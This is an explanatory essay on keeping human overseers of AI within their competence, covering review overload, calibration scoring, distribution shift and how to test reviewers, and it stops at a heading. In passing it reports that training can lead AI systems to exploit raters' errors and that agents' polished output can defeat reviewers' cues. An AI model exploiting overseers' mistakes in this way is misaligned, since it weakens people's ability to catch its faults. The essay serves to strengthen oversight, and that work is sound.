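# Keeping Human Overseers of AI Within the Limits of Their Competence

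## What human overseers of AI do and how their judgment comes to fail

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Laws and company policies rely heavily on human oversight; the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk systems. An overseer is any person whose judgment others use to train, approve, correct or stop an AI system.

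Human oversight works only if overseers judge well, and for that they need familiar kinds of cases, reliable cues, practice with feedback, and enough time and attention. An AI system can take these conditions away. It can produce work that its overseers cannot assess, training can push it towards the mistakes they make, and their skills can fade as it takes over their work. It can also change the world until what they learned no longer applies.

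### The overseer's jobs

Human raters judge an AI system's answers early in its development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these picks, then train the AI system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Training can therefore build a rater's mistakes into the system itself, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

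Approval comes later, when the system is working as an agent, carrying out tasks with many steps on its own. The agent pauses before an action such as deleting a database or sending a payment, and a person decides whether it may continue. Nobody can do this for every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fixed approval points based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, along with live monitoring and batch review. It would also let developers relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable, which is sensible only if the people judging its record were able to spot its failures.

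Overseers also review finished work, as when a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a scan or an engineer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. Software gives the best view of this practice because GitHub, a site where programmers share code, records each proposed change (a "pull request") and the comments on it. OpenAI's Codex agent alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests there within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Among 33,596 pull requests written by agents, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted about 13,000 with any recorded review. Other agents alone reviewed 7,625 of those, people alone reviewed 1,316, and people and agents together reviewed 4,034. Some programmers read changes without leaving a record, so the real human share is higher by an unknown amount. Ag

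ents' code also goes through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

Auditors review decisions after they are made. They sample past cases, read logs and look for patterns that no single case reveals, such as a scan-reading tool that slowly gets worse. Manheim and Homewood (2025) stress in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing works only on failures that auditors can detect, and that it leads to repairs only where someone can still undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

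### Eight engineers and 400 changes a day

At a hypothetical software company, AI agents write the code and eight engineers approve it. The agents submit 400 changes a day, so each engineer gets 50. An engineer who works eight hours with no meetings or lunch has just under ten minutes for each change. Some changes are in programming languages that the engineer reviewing them does not know, and some affect systems that no one on the team built.

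The set-up is plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper argues that the sheer volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding.

Better agents would help the team less than one might expect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), so the agency does more damage even though its reviews are more accurate.

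### What makes a judgment trustworthy

Overseers need to be accurate, but a single accuracy figure can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of the day's 400 changes are faulty. The engineers catch 16 of them, a catch rate of 80%, and wrongly reject 19 of the 380 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. They have judged 377 changes correctly, or about 94%. If they had approved everything without reading it, they would have judged 380 correctly, or 95%, while catching none of the faulty changes. Assessing the engineers therefore requires both rates, and calculating those rates requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to each case, established independently of the engineer being assessed.

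Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an engineer says she is 80% sure about each of a hundred changes and is right about 80 of them, she is well calibrated. She may still be wrong fairly often, but a colleague with limited time can use her stated confidence to decide which changes to check. If an engineer is 99% sure of everything, her confidence doesn't help the colleague choose.

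Knowing when to stop and ask matters most near the limit of what a person can judge. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes that an AI agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help and do something safe until help arrives. The same rule suits the people who oversee AI. An engineer who cannot judge a change can pass it to a more competent judge or a slower procedure (escalation). If neither is available, the team can fall back on a safe default, such as leaving the program as it is. To follow this rule, someone must know where an overseer's competence ends. A written competence domain records the types of case and the working conditions in which tests have shown the overseer's judgment to be reliable.

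Shi and colleagues gathered 3,957 test items on matters such as unsafe agent actions, deception and bias, and had 416 paid raters judge them. Committees of three raters, voting without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the items, while Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. These figures do not describe everyday oversight, because the researchers picked tasks that leave both people and models room for error. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, which is a good reason to keep people in the work, although it is hard to find out which items those are.

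### Five ways of leaving competence

An overseer who judges well today can stop judging well for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

| What has gone wrong | Example from the engineers' work |
|---|---|
| The case is too hard | No one on the team can work out whether a redesigned encryption routine is secure, even with a week to study it. |
| The case is of an unfamiliar kind | An expert in the language Python has to approve a change in Rust, which she has never used. |
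| The skill has faded | An engineer who has not hunted down a fault by hand for a year misses one he would once have seen at a glance. |
| Attention has failed | The forty-fifth change of the day contains the same fault that the engineer caught in the third. |
| The world has changed | Neat comments and passing tests used to be signs of a careful programmer; the agents now supply both with every change, sound or faulty. |

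An AI system causes some of these failures directly, because it writes the work and can hand its overseer code that is too hard or in an unfamiliar language. If the unfamiliar language is Rust, a Rust programmer can review the change instead, but passing an encryption routine that is too hard to a colleague of equal ability doesn't help.

An AI system also directly reduces its overseers' attention, partly through the volume of its output and partly by being right most of the time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects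 fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. All of the agents received updates that year, and if they improved, some of the extra trust was justified. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals had risen most, which fits declining scrutiny better than justified trust, though someone with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

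An AI system can erode its overseers' skills and change the meaning of the signs they rely on. An engineer who hands the work to agents stops practising, which leads to deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire it because a machine now does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted the irony in 1983 that automation erodes the very skill people need when it fails. Signs change their meaning when the system changes the things being judged. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that alter their own future inputs. For example, a program that recommends articles can change what its readers like, or drive some of them away, and then face a different readership. The engineers' agents could similarly change a codebase. After a year, most of what the team thinks of as normal code would be code the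 agents had written.

### Distribution shift, in machines and in people

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a version of this problem called distribution shift, in which the cases a judge meets, or what their features signify, differ from those on which the judge was trained or tested. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds, which can be described using X for what a model sees and Y for the right answer. In covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and use, but P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. For example, a model that learned to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs on grass might meet a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the right answer is still "dog". In semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the link the model learned between appearance and answer no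 longer holds. For example, a model that knows only cats and dogs might meet a fox, which looks much like a dog but is not one.

Plaut collects cases in which such shifts did harm or could have. Networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on other hospitals' images. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify a person crossing away from a crosswalk. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, and it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent played just as skilfully but jumped over the coin and carried on to the right-hand wall. It had learned the wrong goal, which no training level could have revealed.

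For an overseer, X is everything they can see of a case, Y is whether the case is sound, and years of work take the place of training data. The Rust change is a shift in X. A missing permission check is a fault in any language, but the Python expert has never seen what one looks like in Rust. The example of the neat comments and passing tests is a shift in how X relates to Y. Changes look the same as before, but the odds that they are sound are different. This second kind of shift is more dangerous because nothing feels strange to the overseer.

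Some direct evidence suggests that people, too, have a range of familiar inputs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), researchers distorted images in 65 ways and asked volunteers to sort them into 16 categories. Accuracy shifted significantly under 58 of the distortions, but people still did better than chance under 54 of the 65. The groups were small, and sorting pictures is very different from reading code.

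The comparison with models is imperfect. A person can notice that something is odd, slow down, look it up and ask a colleague, which many models do poorly. But no one has a list of the cases an engineer learned from, so no one can check a new case against it. An engineer also changes between being tested and doing the job, if only by getting tired. It is harder still to say whether people's values, as well as their factual judgments, become unreliable in very unfamiliar situations.

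### An overseer who is present and oversight that works

A company can truthfully report that a person approves every change and still have no working oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things that an effective overseer needs. On the engineers' team they would look like this:

- causal power: an engineer's rejection really does keep a change out of the program;
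- epistemic access: she understands enough to see the risk and knows what would avert it;
- self-control: she can keep her mind on the task and act on her decision;
- fitting intentions: she wants to stop faulty changes, and is not just clearing the queue for a bonus.

Lapses of attention damage self-control, and the other four ways overseers end up outside their competence damage epistemic access. Competence is therefore only part of what effective oversight requires, since even a brilliant reviewer can't protect anyone if their objections are ignored.

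Overseers who feel vigilant can still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes contained a silent fault that passed the automatic checks. The study distinguished how vigilant people felt, what checking they did, and whether they found the fault. Participants readily spotted the visible faults but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or because they misread the evidence in front of them.

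Bodkin and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger scale in the public code of 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, much as in early 2024, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But by June 2026 the number of review comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use and 46% on the rest. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and AI tends to write wordier code, which also lowers the rate. Still, outsiders can infer less from a reviewer's name on a change than they used to.

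Manheim and Homewood conclude that whoever deploys a system must make the case that its supervision is adequate, and that pointing to a "human in the loop" is not enough. They also argue that live oversight of AI-written changes to complex systems is not meaningful, because often even the developers do not understand what a change will do. That seems too sweeping for a two-line correction to a well-tested program, but it is probably right for the changes to systems that none of the eight engineers built.

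### The order of the work

To set up oversight by the eight engineers, the team first writes down which cases each of them can judge. This is mostly guesswork at first, so the team then tests the engineers on familiar and unfamiliar changes, planting known errors to see whether they catch them. The results let the team decide who judges which changes. If nobody can judge a change, the team can try to break it into questions that a person can still answer. Once live work starts, someone has to notice when a change is beyond an engineer's competence. If the engineers' verdicts also train the agents, someone also has to keep the agents from learning to exploit the engineers' errors. From then on, the team has to maintain the engineers' skill and alertness, repeat its tests whenever AI changes the field, and find a way to judge whether the whole scheme is good enough to let 400 changes a day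 through.

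## Writing down which cases an overseer can judge

Before testing anyone, the engineering team can make an informed guess about which changes each engineer judges well. The team can start with *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a joint paper by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as firefighting commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment has to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable link to whatever the person is judging. The person also needs long practice with those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

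An experienced fire commander can meet both conditions. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and the commander has seen many fires and how they ended. A stock trader gets plenty of practice and feedback but has no valid cues. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bid up the price, so a trader can practise for thirty years without learning to predict prices.

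Experts cannot always name the cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified the nurses' cues by asking about specific incidents. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An engineer who says that a change "just looks wrong" may also be responding to a real cue, so the team should ask her about particular changes she has rejected before it decides that she has no cues.

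An engineer can also work through a problem slowly, and a careful check may succeed where she has no trained instinct. But people skip checks. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Adding up the prices exposes the mistake in seconds, yet about half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. A team that relies on a check should write it into the working conditions, for example "after running the program on inputs she chose herself".

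### Why confidence does not settle it

Engineers can be badly wrong about what they are able to judge, so asking them is a risky way to draw up the list, even though it would be the quickest. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

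Kahneman and Klein think this happens because confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. People can therefore be very sure of a judgment based on evidence that is flimsy but repetitive. Reviewers of agent-written changes can easily make this mistake, because the same agent may write the code, the comments, the description and the tests. These then all agree with one another, which is weak evidence that the code is right.

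People also misjudge what they know. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about a subject and how familiar they were with particular concepts, some of which did not exist. Those who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to each subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. Warning people that some of the concepts were fictitious did not weaken the effect. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz raised people's opinion of their own knowledge, and they then claimed to be familiar with places that do not exist.

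These people felt like experts, which is different from being experts. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, combined 17 studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who saw themselves as experts, though the effect was modest. So a true expert's "I know this" is some evidence that they do, but the team cannot tell from the words alone whether the speaker is a true expert. The team could use the researchers' method and include an invented software library in the questionnaire about what each engineer knows.

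### Good at one task, poor at the next

A competence domain has to list types of case because a professional's skill is uneven across tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor who is good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail.

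Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and had judged them poor. Those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable, and had been impressed. In the research that Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors were among those who performed well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

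Experts tended to do well when they judged things that stayed the same while they looked, when they did the task repeatedly and got feedback, and when they could break the problem into parts. They tended to do badly when they judged behaviour or met each problem only once. By this standard, reviewing a finished piece of code is a promising task, and predicting what an agent with access to a live database will do next is a poor one. But these features usually occur together, so comparing occupations cannot show how much each one matters. The team should use the list to decide where to be suspicious, not turn it into a score.

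Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, which ran for almost 20 years, is probably the best-known evidence on experts in an unpredictable field. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The experts typically rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. They were far too confident. Events they thought 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Specialists also struggled to do better than people from other fields.

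Kahneman and Klein went too far when they concluded from this study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. By 2022, some 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997 could be scored, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. It uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057 when predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, across forecasts of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092 when predicting which borders would change, which is no real difference.

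The groups were tiny, with 15 proliferation specialists over the two rounds and nine border specialists. Tetlock and colleagues say that the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers had picked slow-moving questions to give them a chance. The contrast is still useful because both groups specialized in international politics, and no one could have told from their credentials which group had an edge.

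A small change in the question can affect how well an overseer judges as much as a change of subject can. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that a financial analyst can put a sensible value on a company but can hardly ever predict how its share price will move. An engineer may likewise be very good at judging whether a change does what the customer asked for but bad at judging whether the program will still be easy to maintain in three years, so her list needs a separate entry for each question.

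Skill may not even carry over to a problem with the same logic. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* reports that professionals performed far worse on a task that was logically identical to one they were good at but lacked its familiar context. This is a good reason to doubt that an engineer who always catches missing permission checks in Python will catch them in Rust.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

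Long experience can teach people the wrong things. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives clear, accurate and prompt feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing, late or misleading. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment, because they find out within a day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain.

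One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. He was infecting them himself, but each new case made him more confident that he could predict the disease.

Feedback can also be one-sided. Larrick and Feiler note that a manager sees how the people she hired turn out but rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Similarly, in code review, if an engineer approves a faulty change, the program may crash and someone may trace the crash back to her, but nothing happens if she rejects a sound one. She could reject good work for years without finding out, so even a very experienced reviewer may have a false alarm rate that nobody has ever corrected. Some wrong approvals stay hidden too,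 because a security hole can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later described the idea using two settings, one where people learn and one where they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, draws on their paper to argue that engineers should build kind systems. The two settings may not match for the eight engineers, who learned to review on code written by people and now review code written by agents.

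### Questions about each type of case

For each type of case on an engineer's list, the team can ask:

- Which signs would tell her that a change of this type is faulty, and why do those signs go with faults?
- If she wrongly approved a change, how would she find out? What if she wrongly rejected one?
- How soon would she know?
- How many cases of this type has she judged and later learned the true answer to?
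- How much time will she have for each case, and which tools?

The engineer should answer the first question, preferably by going through past cases as the nurses did. The other answers should come from records wherever possible, because people judge their own knowledge poorly. The history of a codebase shows how many Rust changes someone has reviewed, and bug reports show how long faults went unnoticed.

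No set number of past cases is enough to make an overseer competent. Chess masters typically need about 10,000 hours of practice, although Larrick and Feiler mention grandmasters who needed only 3,000. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats with far less practice. Variety also matters, because people stop improving when the work no longer challenges them. For example, an engineer who has approved a thousand spelling corrections has learned little about reviewing other kinds of changes.

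Cases an overseer studied in training should count, provided that she learned the right answers. Larrick and Feiler stress that people don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. Medical students, for example, start with what thousands of earlier studies have established and then practise applying it under supervision. An engineer could likewise study old security faults of a kind she would otherwise meet once in a decade.

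The question about tools is easy to overlook. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they also saw the photograph, presumably because the list disrupted how they usually look. An AI-written summary of each change could therefore help a junior engineer but hinder a senior one. The team should treat "with a summary" as a new working condition if it introduces such summaries.

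### When AI breaks a cue

The first question on the list is why a sign is linked to faults. It is there because AI can remove the reason for the link, as it has with neat comments and passing tests. A clear written explanation of a change has the same weakness. It used to be hard to write one without understanding the problem, but an AI agent can easily produce one even for a change that does not work.

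Suppose that, when humans wrote the changes, 80% of sound changes came with a clear explanation and only 20% of faulty ones did. Among 400 changes, 20 of them faulty, an engineer would see clear explanations for 304 sound changes and four faulty ones. The risk of a fault would be about 1.3% for a change with a clear explanation, compared with 5% overall. If agents attach a clear explanation to every change, the risk after reading one is still 5%. An engineer who trusts clear explanations as much as before will underestimate that risk almost fourfold.

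Some cues remain more reliable than others when an agent does the work. A missing permission check is a fault no matter who wrote the code, but tidy formatting and confident wording were signs of good work only because careful people tended to produce them. For each cue on the list, the team can ask whether it would mean the same if the author could produce it without effort or understanding. If not, the team should cross it out for agent-written work and check whether enough cues remain to judge by.

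### The list for one engineer

Suppose the team's Python expert has reviewed code for nine years. A first draft of her list might look like this, assuming ten minutes per change unless otherwise noted.

| Type of case | Reason | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Small correction to a well-tested Python program that the team built | She can run it and see whether it works; she has hundreds of past cases, and mistakes usually surface within days | Inside |
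| The same correction with two minutes to review it | She has never worked at that speed | Unknown |
| Agent-written Python change of more than 500 lines | Several of her usual cues no longer apply, and she knows how only a few such changes turned out | Unknown |
| Python change affecting who can see customer data | Mistakes may cause no visible failure, so her clean record proves little | Unknown |
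| Any change in Rust | She has no past cases and does not know what faults look like | Outside |
| Redesigned encryption routine | A weak routine can run just like a strong one, and she has no training in the field | Outside |

An entry marked "inside" is a prediction, and it becomes part of the engineer's competence domain only once tests have confirmed it. "Outside" means that the team has a specific reason to expect poor judgment, while "unknown" means that it cannot tell. The engineer should not approve "outside" or "unknown" cases on her own, but the distinction helps the team decide what to test. Testing her on large Python changes could soon allow her to approve much more work, while testing her on encryption would probably just confirm that she can't judge it well.

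### Can anyone list the cases in advance?

One objection is that nobody can write such a list properly. The most harmful cases may be ones no one imagined, and Kahneman and Klein themselves say that both professionals and those who observe them find it hard to tell where true expertise ends. But the weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists Klein studied typically resisted giving opinions outside their field, perhaps because they had standard methods and clear feedback and bore the consequences of their errors. Software engineers have some of these conditions, but the feedback on their reviews is less consistent.

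The list only has to name the cases an engineer can judge. The team can treat every other case as outside her competence until it has tested her on it. A type of change that nobody foresaw then goes to a more competent judge or waits.

Under this rule, if the eight engineers' lists cover 250 of the day's 400 changes, the team has to find another way to review the other 150. It will be tempted to move types of case from "unknown" to "inside" just to clear the queue, and it should allow such a move only after a test. I would not count the backlog entirely against the rule, because it also shows how many changes are now reviewed in the mere hope that the engineer can judge them.

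The rule also fails when an unfamiliar case looks like a familiar one. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters at a skyscraper fire where unexpected damage to the heat shielding of the structural supports meant that their experience of other fires no longer applied. A two-line Python correction can switch off a permission check in another part of the program, yet an engineer would naturally file it under small corrections. The team can reduce this risk by sorting changes on facts that software can check, such as the language, the number of lines and whether the change touches anything connected with logins or customer data. The sorting then depends less on the reviewer's first impression, although some changes will still end up in the wrong category.

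## Testing accuracy and calibration on familiar and unfamiliar cases

The team can check the marks on the Python expert's list by giving her changes whose faults it already knows. She gets the same tools and ten minutes per change that she would have in live work. The team then compares her verdicts with the right answers, separately for each type of case.

### Building the test

The hard part is establishing which changes are actually faulty. The team can reuse old changes that later proved faulty, put faults into sound changes on purpose, or pay a specialist to study some changes at length. Somebody has already found the old faults, so they are probably easier to spot than those still hidden. Inserted faults can look artificial, and specialists are expensive and sometimes wrong. Combining these methods is safer, as long as the right answer never comes from the engineer's own earlier verdict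 or from the agent that wrote the change.

For each change, the engineer gives a verdict and says how confident she is in that verdict, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. If she rejects a change, she also says where the fault is. A rejection for the wrong reason should not count as finding the fault, because in live work the agent would then repair the wrong thing.

The test also needs sound changes, or an engineer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. In live work only about one change in twenty is faulty, so a realistic test with 50 faults would need 1,000 changes. The team will have to use a much higher share of faulty changes, and an engineer who notices this may become more suspicious than she is at work.

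*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Some participants first practised finding the system's errors, with feedback, on eight reviews, half of which came with wrong advice. The practice did not help them judge how accurate the system was, but they relied on its advice less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. This suggests that a test full of faults may overstate an engineer's skill, which is one reason to plant errors in her live work later.

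### Turning answers into scores

Two of the scores use only the verdicts:

- catch rate = faulty changes called faulty ÷ all faulty changes
- false alarm rate = sound changes called faulty ÷ all sound changes

To measure calibration, the team sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence. In group k, nₖ is the number of verdicts, cₖ is the average confidence and aₖ is the share that were right. N is the total number of verdicts.

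- calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Suppose an engineer gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right (65%). Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. This doesn't show whether she is overconfident or underconfident, so the team should also subtract her accuracy from her average confidence. The result is 78% − 74% = 4 points of overconfidence. It is smaller than the calibration error because her underconfidence in the 60% verdicts cancels some of her overconfidence in the 90% verdicts.

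The Brier score, which Tetlock used for political forecasts, covers accuracy and confidence together. For verdict i, pᵢ is the stated confidence, and oᵢ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

- Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe a way of splitting the score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised. If a is the share of all verdicts that were right, then Brier score = knowledge + calibration − resolution, where:

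- knowledge = a × (1 − a)
- calibration = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (aₖ − a)²

Resolution measures how well an engineer's confidence separates her right verdicts from her wrong ones. If she is right 74% of the time and says "74%" about every change, her calibration is perfect but her resolution is zero.

### What happens to confidence when cases get harder

People become less confident as questions get harder, but their confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy. They therefore tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which 50 psychology graduate students answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. The students who knew least were right on 85% of the easiest questions, with an average confidence of 82%. On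 the hardest questions, their average confidence was still 68%, well above their accuracy.

The researchers had sorted the questions into easy and hard after seeing the answers, but the pattern was essentially the same when they gave separate easy and hard tests to new volunteers. Some of the effect is built into the scale, because someone who is always right can only be underconfident and someone who is guessing can only be overconfident. The oversight team still has to deal with the miscalibration, whatever its cause.

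Volunteers were also poor at noticing when a task was beyond them. Some guessed whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch and were right 53% of the time, while others predicted from a chart whether a share price would rise and were right 47% of the time. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated in psychology than in general knowledge, and they answered 76% of questions correctly in both. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024) combined 17 studies and found that real knowledge of a topic was associated with less overclaiming. The two findings are in tension, though graduate students are not seasoned experts. A little training helped. People who had studied ten correctly labelled handwriting samples could tell European from American writing 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people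 who saw the samples without labels, and they were much better calibrated. So before the team gives up on an engineer's Rust reviews, it could show her some Rust faults with explanations and then test her on new ones.

An overall average can hide all of this. In a 1960 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, listeners identified words through noise after twelve practice tests with feedback. They seemed well calibrated overall, but tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about clear ones. Similarly, an engineer's calibration could look excellent across all her reviews but be poor in both Python and Rust.

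### One engineer in two languages

Suppose the Python expert's test contains 50 faulty changes in Python and 25 in Rust. She catches 40 of the Python faults (80%) and 11 of the Rust faults (44%), and she states 85% confidence in every verdict. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates that fit such a result reasonably well, is about 67% to 89% for Python and 27% to 63% for Rust. The gap is 36 points, with an interval of roughly 13 to 55. She is almost certainly worse at catching the Rust faults, but the team does not know how much worse.

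Her 85% confidence in Rust does not yet show that she is overconfident, even though she caught only 44% of the faults. Her confidence refers to all her verdicts, including those on sound changes. If the Rust test also contained 75 sound changes and she approved them all, she would be right on 86 changes out of 100, so her 85% would be accurate. When faults are rare, a reviewer can be well calibrated overall and still be dangerous because she misses many of them.

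Suppose instead that the test had as many sound changes as faulty ones, and that she wrongly rejected 3 of the 50 in Python and 5 of the 25 in Rust.

| | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (95% interval) | 80% (67–89%) | 44% (27–63%) |
| False alarm rate | 6% (2–16%) | 20% (9–39%) |
| Verdicts that were right | 87% (79–92%) | 62% (48–74%) |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.29 |

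She is overconfident on the Rust test by about 23 points. Her Brier score on that test is worse than the 0.25 she would have received by reporting 50% confidence every time. Her confidence on the Python test matches her results. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The team can't tell from these figures why she did worse on Rust. The Rust faults may have been subtler, or she may have been tired if the Rust changes came last, so the team should mix the Rust and Python changes together and use the same kinds of fault in both. The figures are also not enough to decide whether she should approve Python changes alone. An 80% catch rate means missing four of every twenty faults, which may be acceptable for display errors and unacceptable for leaks of customer data.

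### How many cases a test needs

To measure a catch rate to within a margin w on either side, the team needs roughly this many faulty changes, where p is the catch rate it expects:

- n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

To estimate a catch rate near 80%, the team would need about 62 faults for a margin of 10 points and about 246 for a margin of 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many faults. Comparisons can require even more. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a catch rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, the team would need about 290 faults of each kind.

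The team may only want to know whether an engineer meets some minimum catch rate. If she catches 29 faults out of 29, the team can be 95% confident that her true catch rate is above 90%. But an engineer who really catches 95% of faults would get a perfect score only 23% of the time. For her to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would need nearly 200 faults and would have to allow some misses.

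These calculations assume that each fault is an independent trial. Twenty-five Rust changes that all lack the same permission check reveal little more about an overseer's accuracy than one such change would. A few trick questions can also distort the results of a short test, so Lichtenstein and colleagues recommend using many items.

A test with 62 faulty changes and 62 sound ones, at ten minutes each, takes one engineer nearly 21 hours and covers only one type of case. All eight engineers can use the same test if they don't discuss it, but the team still cannot test everything this thoroughly. It can save long tests for the types of case where it hopes to let someone approve changes alone. Short tests are enough to rule people out, as when 25 faults showed that the Python expert should not approve Rust changes.

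### When the overseer has AI advice

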